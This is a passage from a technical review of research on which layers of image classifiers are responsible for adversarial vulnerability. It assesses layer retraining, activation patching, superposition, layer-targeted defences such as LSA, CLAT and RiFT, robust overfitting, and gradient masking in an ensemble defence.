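The networks with natural late layers are the most direct test of the idea, and they lost from about a fifth to more than half of their robust accuracy. The retrained networks recovered most of that loss, but their late layers had also been trained against attacks. This shows that adversarial training of the rest of the network is quick when the early part is robust, but it doesn't show that the rest can do without such training.

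In tests with AutoAttack, the retrained networks did as well as or better than the fully trained ones. These results are less convincing because the fully trained ResNet-18 scored 39.45% under AutoAttack and 38.5% under PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. The procedure also used accuracy on the test images to decide when to stop training, and kept the best of ten trials, which favours the retrained networks.

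The measured dependency did not distinguish robust from vulnerable late layers either. It was often higher with natural late layers than with ones retrained against attacks. Craig and colleagues acknowledge that mutual information alone may not capture what matters. It measures how much a layer depends on the previous one, but not whether it relies on the parts an attacker can change.

### Whether the retrained layers were at fault

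A successful repair shows that changing a layer is one way to prevent the failure, but the other layers may still be vulnerable, as in the two-layer network. For example, adversarially trained early layers may remove a disturbance that vulnerable late layers would otherwise amplify.

For the same reason, the experiment by Shafahi and colleagues shows only that natural training does no harm at the end of a network whose earlier layers are robust. It leaves open whether the last layers of an ordinary network are vulnerable. The retrained layers learned from clean pictures but received robust features, so their weights may be quite unlike those of late layers trained on natural features.

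Different groups of layers can also substitute for each other. In the ResNet of Bakiskan and colleagues, training everything after the first five convolutions against attacks gave 43.10%, and training only the first 13 gave 45.81%. Both figures are close to the fully robust network's 48.38%, although the naturally trained layers were at opposite ends of the two networks. The two adversarially trained groups overlap in the second and third residual stages, so these middle stages might be able to provide much of the robustness by themselves.

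The overlap alone can't establish this, because a network may be able to do without any one of several layers but not without all of them, as Zhang and colleagues found when they reset several blocks at once. But Gowda and colleagues did retrain only the second and third stages of a naturally trained ResNet-18. Among their partly retrained networks, this one stood out because its robust accuracy stayed stable over a long training run, whereas robust accuracy under ordinary adversarial training peaked and then declined. They describe its performance as competitive, which is some evidence in favour of the middle layers on CIFAR-10 as well as on ImageNet, though robust accuracy can be stable without being high.

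## Can replacing hidden activations identify the cause of a misclassification?

Activation patching lets an experimenter study a single misclassification by overwriting some of the hidden activations while the network processes one image. The weights stay fixed, whereas retraining a layer changes how the network processes every image. Researchers have used activation patching mostly on language models.

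### Patching a clean image and its attacked version

The test needs a clean image x that the network classifies correctly and an attacked version x′ that it misclassifies. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a procedure that takes this form for an image classifier:

1. Run the network on x and save its activations.
2. Run the network on x′, but overwrite a chosen part of one layer's output with the saved values.
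3. Let the later layers run as usual and record the label.
4. Repeat for other parts and other layers.

If the correct label returns, clean values in that part were sufficient to restore it. The test also works in reverse, by inserting attacked values into the clean run. If the label then becomes wrong, the clean values there were necessary for the correct label.

Replacing a layer's whole output in a simple chain of layers does not help locate the cause of a misclassification. Every later layer computes its output from hₗ alone, so once the clean hₗ(x) has replaced the attacked hₗ(x′), the network must return the clean answer. This holds even at depth 0, where the patch swaps the attacked picture for the clean one. A sweep through a VGG would therefore restore every label at every layer. The same is true of a ResNet if the patch covers everything that passes forward, including the shortcut.

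To tell locations apart, the experimenter has to replace only part of a representation:

h̃ₗ = m · hₗ(x) + (1 − m) · hₗ(x′)

Here m is a mask with a 1 for each entry to restore and a 0 for each to leave attacked. It might select one channel or one region of the image.

In the two-layer network from the first section, layer 1 outputs (1, 1) for the clean input and (0.75, −1.5) for the attacked one, and layer 2 adds the two values. Replacing the first attacked value with its clean value gives a score of −0.5, which is still wrong, but replacing the second gives the correct sign, with a score of 1.75, so the error came through the second value. Restoring the second coordinate of the input also gives 1.75, so the test identifies the coordinate but not the layer. Moving the factor of ten from layer 1 to layer 2 changes the gain of each layer but not these scores.

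In a residual block, hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + gₗ(hₗ₋₁), the experimenter can restore the output of gₗ to its clean value and leave the shortcut hₗ₋₁ at its value under attack. If the correct label returns, the misclassification depended on what gₗ added. The fault may still lie in an earlier layer, because the restored output was computed from clean inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that restoring a late component can hide important earlier ones. Path patching reduces this problem by changing only what one component passes to one other component.

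Image regions raise a similar difficulty, because restoring one region late in a network may also undo damage from other regions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) copied activations between unattacked images in vision transformers that count objects. These networks keep a separate vector, or token, for each patch of the image. Copying in the token of an extra object changed the count from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying an object's token from an image where it was alone into an image with two objects lowered the count from 2 to 1, although both objects were still in the picture. By that depth, the token held information about the whole image.

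### Why restoring and inserting can disagree

Suppose an attack lowers a score by 1.5 through each of two channels, and the label is correct as long as the score is positive. The table shows the results for two clean scores.

| Clean score | Attacked score | One channel restored | One channel attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 (correct) | 0.5 (correct) |
| 1 | −2 | −0.5 (wrong) | −0.5 (wrong) |

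When the clean score is 2, restoring either channel alone repairs the error, but attacking either one alone doesn't cause it. When the clean score is 1, restoring only one channel doesn't repair the error, but attacking only one is enough to cause it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the first case to an OR gate, where one clean channel is enough, and the second to an AND gate, where the network needs both. The disturbance is the same in both cases, so the results differ only because of how far the clean score can fall before the network misclassifies the input.

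At a single layer, restoring clean values to some channels in the attacked run produces the same hidden vector as inserting attacked values into all the other channels in the clean run. Testing every combination of channels in one direction therefore covers both directions. Experimenters usually test only small groups of channels, so the choice of direction matters.

Redundancy can also hide a cause. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components in language models that become active when another component fails. In one case the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so disrupting only the main component made it look less important than it was.

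*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a patch along a single direction in the hidden space can succeed for the wrong reason. In a simple example, a network has three hidden values (a, b, c) and a score of b + c. The clean image gives (2, 0, 1) and the attacked one gives (−2, 0, −1), so the score falls from 1 to −1 because of c. Restoring only the component along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (0, 2, −1), which returns the score to 1. But the score doesn't depend on a, and the attack never changed b. The patch used the difference in a to change b, and left c, the real cause, at its attacked value.

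### Attacking a few channels of the first layer

Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, took channels from runs on attacked images and inserted them into runs on clean images in three convolutional networks. A channel, or feature map, is the output of one filter at every position in the image. They did this only in the first convolutional layer and used only test images that the network classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. The networks had no defences, and the APGD attack reduced the accuracy of all three to zero.

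| Data | Network | Channels in the layer | Budget | Effect of inserting attacked channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 3 and 7 | Four convolutions | 16 | 0.30 | Serious loss only with almost half of the channels |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-20 | 16 | 8/255 | One channel cost up to 19 points, and three cost up to 98 |
| Imagenette | EfficientNetV2 | 32 | 8/255 | Four channels cost more than 50 points |

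Three attacked channels can be enough to cause the CIFAR-10 network's failure, but most of the 560 possible sets of three from the 16 channels had little effect. This contrast is good evidence that some channels matter much more than others, because the layer, the attack and the number of channels stayed the same. Restoring the three channels that caused the failure might not prevent it, because the other 13 together might also be enough to cause it.

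A mixture of clean and attacked channels is also an unnatural input for the later layers. The first convolution of a ResNet-20 turns 3,072 colour values into 16,384 numbers. Because it is linear, its possible outputs fill at most 3,072 dimensions. A mixture will usually fall outside that space, which means no picture could produce it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines this general problem with patching. Most mixtures did little harm, so an unnatural input is not enough to break the network, but it may have added to the largest effects. Inserting random changes of the same size into the same three channels would help to separate the effect of unnatural input from that of the attack.

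Coppola and Lee repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the Carlini–Wagner attack and HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. With these attacks, accuracy collapsed only when they replaced almost all the channels. They conclude that different attacks affect the hidden representations in very different ways.

A simpler explanation may be that the attacks overshoot by different amounts. APGD is designed to raise the loss as far as the budget allows, whereas the other two are designed to find the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. If a perturbation only just succeeds, removing a small part of it restores the correct label. The number of channels needed would then depend on the attack's strength as well as on the network. The ranking of channel combinations by their effect on the class scores was nearly the same for all three attacks, which fits this explanation.

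Channels whose filters had larger weights also tended to be more vulnerable. Coppola and Lee suggest that large weights enlarge the disturbance. But in a ResNet, batch normalisation normally cancels a filter's overall scale, so large weights alone can't be the cause.

Coppola and Lee patched only the first layer, so their experiment can't show that it is more responsible for the misclassification than later layers. Replacing all of a layer's channels with those from the attacked input causes a misclassification at any depth, so a fair comparison would look for the smallest share of channels that causes one at each layer.

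### Patching vision transformers

Few studies from 2025 or 2026 apply activation patching to image classifiers under small-perturbation attacks. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) calls the use of such methods for adversarial robustness unexplored. It used patching to find vulnerable attention heads in text classifiers. Setting the outputs of those heads to zero improved accuracy on attacked text and preserved performance on clean text.

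The closest experiment on images weakened activations instead of replacing them with clean values. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* multiplied the activations of neurons specific to attacked images by a factor below 0.5. In a 12-layer transformer, weakening them in layer 0 alone restored most of the accuracy. When the weakening began at the last layer and extended to earlier ones, accuracy stayed near zero until it reached about layer 3.

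This seems to locate the problem in the early layers, but the shortcuts could explain part of the difference. By the last layers, the shortcuts already carry the disturbance, so weakening a few neurons there doesn't remove it.

An early change may also just disrupt a perturbation that PGD tuned to the original network. Before the treatment, the transformer's accuracy on a 100-class part of ImageNet was 68.0% under single-step FGSM and 11.7% under 100 steps of PGD. Afterwards, it was 72.3% under FGSM and 71.3% under PGD. PGD was then only slightly more effective than FGSM, as we would expect if the treatment mainly disrupted the tuning. The study reports no new attack on the modified network, which would be needed to test this explanation.

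In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) patched an open version of CLIP at a finer level to study a different kind of attack. A typographic attack adds a visible word to a picture so that the model names the word instead of the object. The researchers replaced what passed along each connection between the network's components, and removed the connection if the replacement barely changed the class scores. The remaining connections form a circuit, which in this case is the route by which the word reaches the output.

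They then subtracted the typical difference between attacked and clean activations from the components in this circuit. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Changing connections into the early layers was enough to produce this effect, and changing random circuits of the same size did not produce it. The random control makes this better evidence of location than the neuron experiment. But a written word occupies one part of the image and has a meaning that CLIP learned to recognise, so a perturbation spread thinly over all the pixels may not act through such a small circuit.

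A successful circuit may not be the only one. Żukowska and colleagues searched for the circuit of a single object class several times, using different pictures each time. For any two of the resulting circuits, 60% to 80% of the connections found in either one were in both. The researchers suggest that overlapping groups of connections can perform the same function.

Two other studies include findings about first layers. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared an ordinary circuit for one picture of a bird in a CIFAR-10 ResNet with a circuit proved to withstand a small perturbation. The robust circuit used the ordinary circuit's three first-layer filters and a fourth. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) estimated how much each attention head in the first block of an attack-resistant version of CLIP adds to robustness. A small minority of heads slightly reduced robustness, and the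 heads that added most focused on plain white regions. Neither analysis compares the first layer with later ones.

### When features overlap

A perturbation may not act through identifiable channels at all. Researchers often assume that a network represents each feature, such as fur or a wheel, by a direction in its hidden space. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with length 1, then reading feature j from the hidden representation gives

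vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

The sum is interference from other features. It usually stays small on ordinary pictures because few features are active at once. But an attacker can raise 50 features by only 0.1 each, and if each overlaps feature j by 0.2, the reading for feature j rises by 1.0.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable as they packed in more features per dimension, but was tentative about extending this result to real networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) repeated the test with networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. Gorton and Lewis controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

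Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, designed a classification task in which they could recompute the true label after every attack. Each input contains numbers that count as evidence for one of k classes, and the class with the largest total is correct. A linear layer compresses the input into m dimensions, and another reads k scores from them. Let W be the compressing matrix and wⱼ the vector that reads the score for class j. The best perturbation of a given Euclidean size for raising class t above class s then points along

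Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ)

PGD perturbations matched this direction closely, with average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. But in a linear network, this direction is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so PGD would follow it with or without superposition. The match is therefore weak evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability.

Changing the number of dimensions gives better evidence. When m equalled k, the network gave each class a direction at right angles to the others. None of 1,000 attack attempts changed the predicted class without also changing the true one. The next table shows robust accuracy (%) as the classes became more crowded.

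| Dimensions | One class per dimension | Two classes per dimension | Three classes per dimension | Four classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

The number of classes alone can't explain the fall. Ten classes in five dimensions gave 87.2%, while eight classes in two dimensions gave 11.1%.

An example with three classes in two dimensions shows why channel patching can miss such a cause. Let the class directions be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), and the evidence for the classes be 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The hidden representation is (0.4, 0.6), and the network correctly chooses class 2. An attacker then raises only the evidence for class 3, from 0 to 0.2. The hidden representation becomes about (0.54, 0.46), and the network chooses class 1, although class 2 still has the most evidence.

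Restoring either hidden value brings back the class 2 prediction. Inserting only one of the attacked values doesn't change the prediction, so a search that inserts one channel at a time would find no harmful channel. Restoring the representation along class 3's direction removes the whole disturbance, but the experimenter would have to know that direction already.

### Superposition in real image classifiers

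Researchers can't list all the features of a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on ImageNet ResNet-18s and found that the activations of more robust networks were easier to reconstruct with the same number of active features. They interpret this as less superposition. Robust networks may instead ignore fine detail, in which case their activations would vary in fewer ways and be easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

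Attacked images also activated more features than clean ones. Under PGD, the number was 12% higher after the first convolution and 179% higher after the last residual stage. This is consistent with a disturbance spreading between overlapping features as it passes through the network, but it doesn't show that the extra features caused the wrong labels.

In a preliminary experiment that comes closer to a patching test, Stevinson and colleagues replaced a whole layer's activations in a CLIP model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Replacing a whole layer is informative here because the new values aren't the clean ones. The model misclassified every attacked picture before the replacement. Replacing layer 2, 5 or 8 raised its accuracy on those pictures to only 1% to 2%, and replacing layer 11 raised it to 11%. Most of the harmful disturbance therefore survived in a form that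 the autoencoder's features could express.

In their main experiment on real classifiers, they changed the overlap directly, but only just before the output. They trained vision transformers with a narrow layer of m dimensions before the class scores and varied m. For each successful attack, they measured how much the perturbation changed each class score and compared these changes with the pattern predicted from the overlaps between the class vectors. They left out the original and new classes because including them would have inflated the match.

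On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer, a network without convolutions or attention, showed the same trend. Some of the correlation is built into the measure, because both patterns come from the same class vectors, and in two dimensions a successful attack has few directions available. Still, the overlaps seem to influence which other classes an attack disturbs.

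Overlap between class vectors does not seem to explain why the CIFAR-10 transformers were vulnerable. Widening the narrow layer from two dimensions to ten reduced the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, but robust accuracy at a budget of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, so it fell relative to clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues take the low robust accuracy at every width as evidence that vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. It also shows that removing most of the overlap at the last layer leaves the network almost as easy to attack. Stevinson and colleagues state that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

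Overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible, since the experiment left those layers free to use superposition. The most direct evidence so far from a real classifier points to particular channels, but it comes only from first layers and from attacks on undefended networks. It doesn't rule out overlap, because a vulnerable channel may be one that many features share. Patching has not yet shown which layer causes the misclassification. Finding out would require inserting and restoring equal shares of the channels at every depth of one network, using both perturbations that only just succeed and ones that use the full budget.

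## Does acting on the layers a diagnosis names make a network more robust?

Some defences treat only the layers that a measurement identifies as vulnerable, so they also test the measurement. If the measurement is correct, treating those layers should raise robust accuracy more than treating other layers in the same way.

An improvement over the untreated network is weaker evidence for a diagnosis, because the treatment might help at any layer. Suppose a method identifies layer 5 as vulnerable, and a penalty on layer 5 raises robust accuracy from 48% to 51%. If the same penalty on layer 12 also gives 51%, the gain is no evidence that layer 5 was especially vulnerable. The treatments being compared should also act on the same number of weights, since a layer with two million weights gives training more room to improve the network than a layer with two thousand.

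### Penalising the layers with the largest disturbance

Layer Sustainability Analysis, or LSA, applies this idea directly. Khalooei, Homayounpour and Amirmazlaghani (2022), in *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis framework*, score each layer by the relative error between its outputs for clean and attacked pictures, which is the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR). They compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of this score over all layers and a sample of pictures. A layer goes on the list of most vulnerable layers if

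PSRₗ − μ > ησ

where η is a cut-off that the user tunes for each network. The PSR accumulates along the network, so a layer can make the list because of growth that happened before it. If one layer multiplies the PSR by five and the next leaves it unchanged, both get the same score.

Khalooei and colleagues then train a new network adversarially with an extra penalty, summed over the listed layers:

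loss = L( f(x + δ), y ) + Σ γₗ · PSRₗ

The constants γₗ set the strength of the penalty. A layer can reduce the penalty without becoming more robust to the attack. For example, if an attack changes a hidden value from 1 to 1.5, the PSR is 0.5. Adding 9 to the layer's output turns these values into 10 and 10.5, which lowers the PSR to 0.05, and the next layer can subtract the 9.

They compared layers only on Moon, a toy problem in which a network has to separate two interleaved half-circles of points. The network had three hidden layers, and LSA identified the third as vulnerable. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over clean points and five strengths of the single-step FGSM attack. "Fast" is single-step training from a random starting point.

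| Adversarial training method | No penalty | First hidden layer penalised | Second hidden layer penalised | Third hidden layer penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.0 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 83.1 |
| PGD | 76.7 | 77.5 | 76.5 | 78.9 |
| Fast | 79.9 | 77.4 | 77.6 | 82.3 |
| TRADES | 79.6 | 77.0 | 77.3 | 84.3 |

Penalising the third layer gave the best result with all four methods, and penalising either of the other layers lowered the average in seven of eight cases. A correct diagnosis would explain this result, but penalties might also work better close to the output. The third layer's output depends on the weights of all three hidden layers, so a penalty there trains all three, while a penalty on the first layer's output trains only the first. The toy problem also differs greatly from image classification. A naturally trained network averaged 77.7% on it, more than the network trained against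 PGD without a penalty.

In their image experiments, Khalooei and colleagues penalised one chosen layer per network and did not try others. On MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy under FGSM from 33.73% to 55.52% at a budget of 0.5, but only from 96.97% to 97.17% at 0.3, the budget used in training. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, accuracy rose from 72.21% to 73.35% for a VGG-19 and from 47.11% to 48.17% for a WideResNet. They report overall CIFAR-10 gains of 8.52% and 7.55%, but these are sums of the differences at five budgets, including zero, and the average gains are 1.7 and 1.5 points.

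These results provide little evidence about the diagnosis, because FGSM is a weak attack and the paper is inconsistent about which layers LSA identified. Counting from zero, it lists layers 2, 0 and 1 as the most vulnerable in the MNIST network, the VGG-19 and the WideResNet respectively, but then penalises layers 0, 1 and 1.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* classifies network traffic rather than images. It puts a similar penalty on both hidden layers of a small network and learns a weight for each, but the two weights ended up almost equal.

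### Fine-tuning the layers with the highest gain

A more recent defence, CLAT, allows a better comparison, because it freezes every layer it does not treat. In *Boosting Adversarial Robustness with CLAT*, Gopal, Yang and colleagues (2025) define a layer's weakness Wₗ as the average size of the change in its output under attack, divided by the number of entries Nₗ. The layer's criticality index Cₗ is the growth in weakness from the previous layer:

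Wₗ = average of ‖hₗ(x + δ) − hₗ(x)‖ / Nₗ

Cₗ = Wₗ / Wₗ₋₁

The index resembles the layer gain, but uses the number of entries instead of the size of the clean signal. It therefore tends to be higher where the representation shrinks, as does the measure of Yun and colleagues. The first layer has no predecessor, so its index is just its weakness and is hard to compare with the others.

In principle, measuring each layer's weakness requires finding the worst perturbation for that layer. Gopal and colleagues instead use one PGD attack on the network's output for all layers. Ten images give nearly the same list of layers as a hundred.

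Gopal and colleagues first put the network through ordinary adversarial training, typically for 50 epochs (passes through the training data). They then select the roughly 5% of layers that score highest on the index and freeze the rest. They train the selected layers to classify clean pictures correctly and to change their outputs as little as possible under attacks aimed at those outputs. Every ten epochs, they recompute the index and select again.

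They also applied the same treatment to randomly chosen layers and to the layers with the lowest index. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.03.

| Network | Ordinary adversarial training | Highest index | Lowest index | Random layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 47.56 | 49.91 | 48.81 | 39.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 46.22 | 49.45 | 47.10 | 40.29 |
| ResNet-18 | 40.48 | 42.86 | 40.91 | 33.50 |

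Treating the layers with the highest index worked best in all three networks, beating random layers by 9 to 10 points. That lead is weaker evidence for the index than its size suggests, because random layers also did 7 to 9 points worse than the lowest-ranked layers. Random layers should on average have a higher index than the lowest-ranked ones, so they should have done better if the index measured what matters. Something else must have harmed the random runs. Gopal and colleagues chose the best number of layers separately for the highest-index and lowest-index runs, and may not have tuned the random runs in the same way.

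The lead over the lowest-index layers, 1.10 to 2.35 points, is more informative. Even acting on the lowest-index layers produced 18% to 53% of the gain over ordinary adversarial training, so part of the benefit does not depend on choosing the right layers. The comparison is also imperfect because the selected groups could differ in their number of layers and weights.

The selected layers changed quickly during fine-tuning. In ResNet-50 they were layers 34, 41 and 48 at epoch 70, 48, 3 and 36 at epoch 80, and 36, 2 and 40 at epoch 90. Gopal and colleagues found no consistent movement towards earlier or later layers. Within each architecture, the initial lists for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were similar, which they take as a sign that criticality comes from the architecture. But the lists also depend heavily on the current weights, since they changed within ten epochs.

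When they kept the initial selection throughout, robust accuracy fell to 46.08% for ResNet-50 and 47.12% for DenseNet-121, slightly below ordinary adversarial training. They conclude that the selection has to follow the index as it changes. But changing the selection also trains more of the network. In ResNet-50, it trained seven different layers instead of three, so a fairer control would train seven other layers on an equally long schedule.

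CLAT also gave some robustness to naturally trained networks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 reached 35.67% accuracy under attack and 78.23% on clean images. Its accuracy under attack was far higher than Bakiskan and colleagues obtained by retraining a single layer of a natural ResNet, but well below the 59.54% that CLAT achieved under PGD after ordinary adversarial training. Training a few layers at a time can therefore add considerable robustness, but it works much better when the other layers have already been adversarially trained.

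### Changing the layer that matters least

A diagnosis can also predict which layers are safe to change. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, recover some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training. They fine-tune one layer of an adversarially trained network on clean images, so they need a layer that can change without making the network less robust.

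They call their measure module robust criticality, or MRC, where each module is a single layer. Let R be the average loss on attacked pictures, θ all the network's weights, and θᵢ the weights of layer i. Then

MRCᵢ = max over ‖Δθᵢ‖ ≤ 0.1 · ‖θᵢ‖ of R(θ + Δθᵢ) − R(θ)

A layer's MRC is the largest rise in adversarial loss that can result from changing only that layer's weights by up to 10% of their size. Because this limit is proportional to the size of the weights, the layer's scale does not affect its score.

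An exact calculation would need new attacks after every change to the weights. To save time, Zhu and colleagues attack the original network once, then use gradient ascent to find weight changes that raise the loss on the resulting images. This can underestimate the true maximum loss.

A low MRC means that even the most damaging weight change within the limit barely raises the adversarial loss, so fine-tuning within the same limit cannot raise it much either. A high MRC is less conclusive, because fine-tuning on clean pictures may not move the weights in the most damaging direction. Zhu and colleagues therefore fine-tune the layer with the lowest MRC. They then test weighted averages of the original and fine-tuned weights, and choose the one with the highest clean accuracy among those that lose no more than 0.1 points of robust accuracy.

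In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the least critical layer was a convolution in the second of the four residual stages. The worst weight change found in that layer reduced robust accuracy by 2.86 points. In the most critical layer, a convolution in the last stage, the worst change found reduced robust accuracy by 53.03 points, almost to zero. The most critical layer has 16 times as many weights in the standard design, which may explain part of the difference, because a layer with more weights can be changed in more harmful ways.

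The method, RiFT, raised clean accuracy by 0.48 to 2.53 points across nine combinations of network and dataset, while robust accuracy barely changed. Zhu and colleagues also compared different choices of layer in the ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with robust accuracy measured by ten-step PGD.

| Layers fine-tuned | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.46 | 53.63 |
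| Least critical layer | 83.44 | 53.65 |
| Most critical layer | 83.36 | 52.48 |
| Last layer | 83.35 | 52.75 |
| All layers | 83.56 | 52.66 |

Fine-tuning any one layer raised clean accuracy by about two points, but the network kept its robustness only when the least critical layer was fine-tuned. This supports the measure's main prediction, though the difference is small. Fine-tuning the most critical layer lowered robustness by 1.15 points, while the worst weight change could lower it by 53.

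Part of the difference may come from the averaging step. The result for the least critical layer is the average chosen to keep robust accuracy close to its original value. The other three results fall about a point below that value, so they can't have met the same rule. But Zhu and colleagues also plotted all the averages for each choice, and only the least critical layer preserved robustness there too.

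MRC does not work well for groups of layers. Fine-tuning the two least critical layers together lowered robust accuracy to 52.47%, slightly below what fine-tuning the whole network gave. The two layers were not redundant together, even though each was nearly redundant while the others stayed fixed. Zhang, Bengio and Singer found the same pattern when they reset layers to their initial weights.

The most critical layer by MRC is near the output, while natural retraining did the most damage in the early layers. These findings may be compatible, because MRC measures the effect of the worst possible change rather than that of ordinary training on clean pictures. MRC also describes networks that are already robust, and a layer critical to their robustness need not be the one that makes an undefended network vulnerable.

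Gopal and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 reaches 55.37% robust accuracy under PGD with CLAT and 53.65% with RiFT. However, the RiFT figure is identical to the one Zhu and colleagues obtained at a budget of 8/255, and Gopal and colleagues used a smaller budget of 0.03, or 7.65/255. If they took the figure from the earlier paper, the comparison slightly favours CLAT.

### Where overfitting happens

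During adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then declines, even though the loss on attacked training images keeps falling. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) documents this effect, known as robust overfitting. In one run, robust accuracy reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate but fell to 48.6% by the end of training. Changing the size of the network did not prevent the decline.

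Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On Intriguing Layer-Wise Properties of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, divided networks into groups of layers and traced robust overfitting mostly to training the later ones. To reduce it, they trained the early layers as usual and regularised the later ones. They report that two versions of this method eliminated robust overfitting and gave higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training.

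That comparison shows that the remedy works, but it doesn't by itself confirm that the overfitting is in the later layers. Confirming that would require showing that the same regularisation works less well on the early layers. Overfitting in the later layers is plausible, though, because they usually hold most of a network's weights and so have the most capacity to memorise training pictures.

Even if robust overfitting does arise in the later layers, the attack may do its damage elsewhere. Robust overfitting is a gap in robust accuracy between training and test pictures, while adversarial vulnerability is a gap in accuracy between clean and attacked ones. Regularising the later layers could therefore improve robust accuracy on new pictures even if the disturbance grows mostly in the early layers.

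CLAT also reduced robust overfitting, although the layers it first selected in DenseNet-121 (39, 14, 1, 3 and 88) came from several depths. This does not contradict Nguyen and colleagues, because CLAT freezes nearly all the other layers, including most of the late ones, and a frozen layer can't overfit any further.

Early layers seem to matter more in catastrophic overfitting, a different failure in which a network trained with single-step attacks becomes highly vulnerable to multi-step ones. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) found that the earlier layers changed sooner and more severely, while the later layers were relatively insensitive. Which layers need treatment can therefore depend on the kind of adversarial training as well as the network.

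### A defence built from intermediate layers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that probes on intermediate layers still classified most pictures correctly when an attack fooled the network's output, so they combined predictions from many layers into one label. They expected that an attacker would then have to fool layers at several depths with the same perturbation.

The defence in "Ensemble everything everywhere" also changes the input. It makes four versions of each picture, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and adds random noise, small shifts, and changes in contrast and colour. It then enlarges the smaller versions to full size and feeds all four to the network together.

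A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' predictions, starting from a table of scores with one row per layer and one column per class. It subtracts each row's highest score from every score in that row, then does the same for each column. It then takes the third-highest value in each column and predicts the class whose value is greatest. This prevents a single overconfident layer from determining the label.

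On CIFAR-10, Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported 41.44% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the multi-resolution input alone, 53.12% after adding the intermediate layers, and 71.88% after combining three such networks from separate runs. None of these networks was adversarially trained, yet the last result was close to the best on the RobustBench leaderboard. They tested 128 images, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

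Their own results already gave reasons to doubt that the intermediate layers provided much protection. Combining only the final layers of three checkpoints from the end of a single training run gave 67.97%. In another test, averaging the layers' scores gave no clear advantage over using the last layer alone. Both lost their robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of around 3/255, while CrossMax kept some up to 5/255. If the protection came from the layers' different weaknesses, we would expect a simple average to benefit too.

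### How gradient masking hid the weakness

Gradient masking occurs when harmful perturbations exist near an input but the network's gradients do not lead an attacker to them. For example, if a defence rounds its scores to whole numbers, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. PGD then has no direction to follow and stays where it started, even if a slightly larger step would change the label. Randomness in a defence can have a similar effect, because the gradient from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next.

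Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, measured the loss along a direction known to lead to a harmful perturbation and another at right angles to it. The resulting surface had many sharp spikes, where an attack that follows gradients can easily get stuck. Holding the random changes to the input constant removed most of the spikes, but a significant local minimum remained.

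CrossMax hides gradients because only a few of the scores determine its result. Suppose three layers give the classes dog and car the scores (4, 1), (3, 2) and (2, 3), and the rule takes the middle value instead of the third-highest. After the subtractions, the rows are (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The middle values are 0 for dog and −1 for car, so dog wins. The −1 comes entirely from the second layer. Small changes to the first and third layers' scores don't affect the result, so the gradient contains no information about how to fool those layers. If the rule averaged the scores instead, all three layers would contribute.

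Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the original attack was strong enough to trust. They retrained the defence's final layer so that every picture was certain to have a harmful perturbation nearby. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failure to find a perturbation was poor evidence that none existed.

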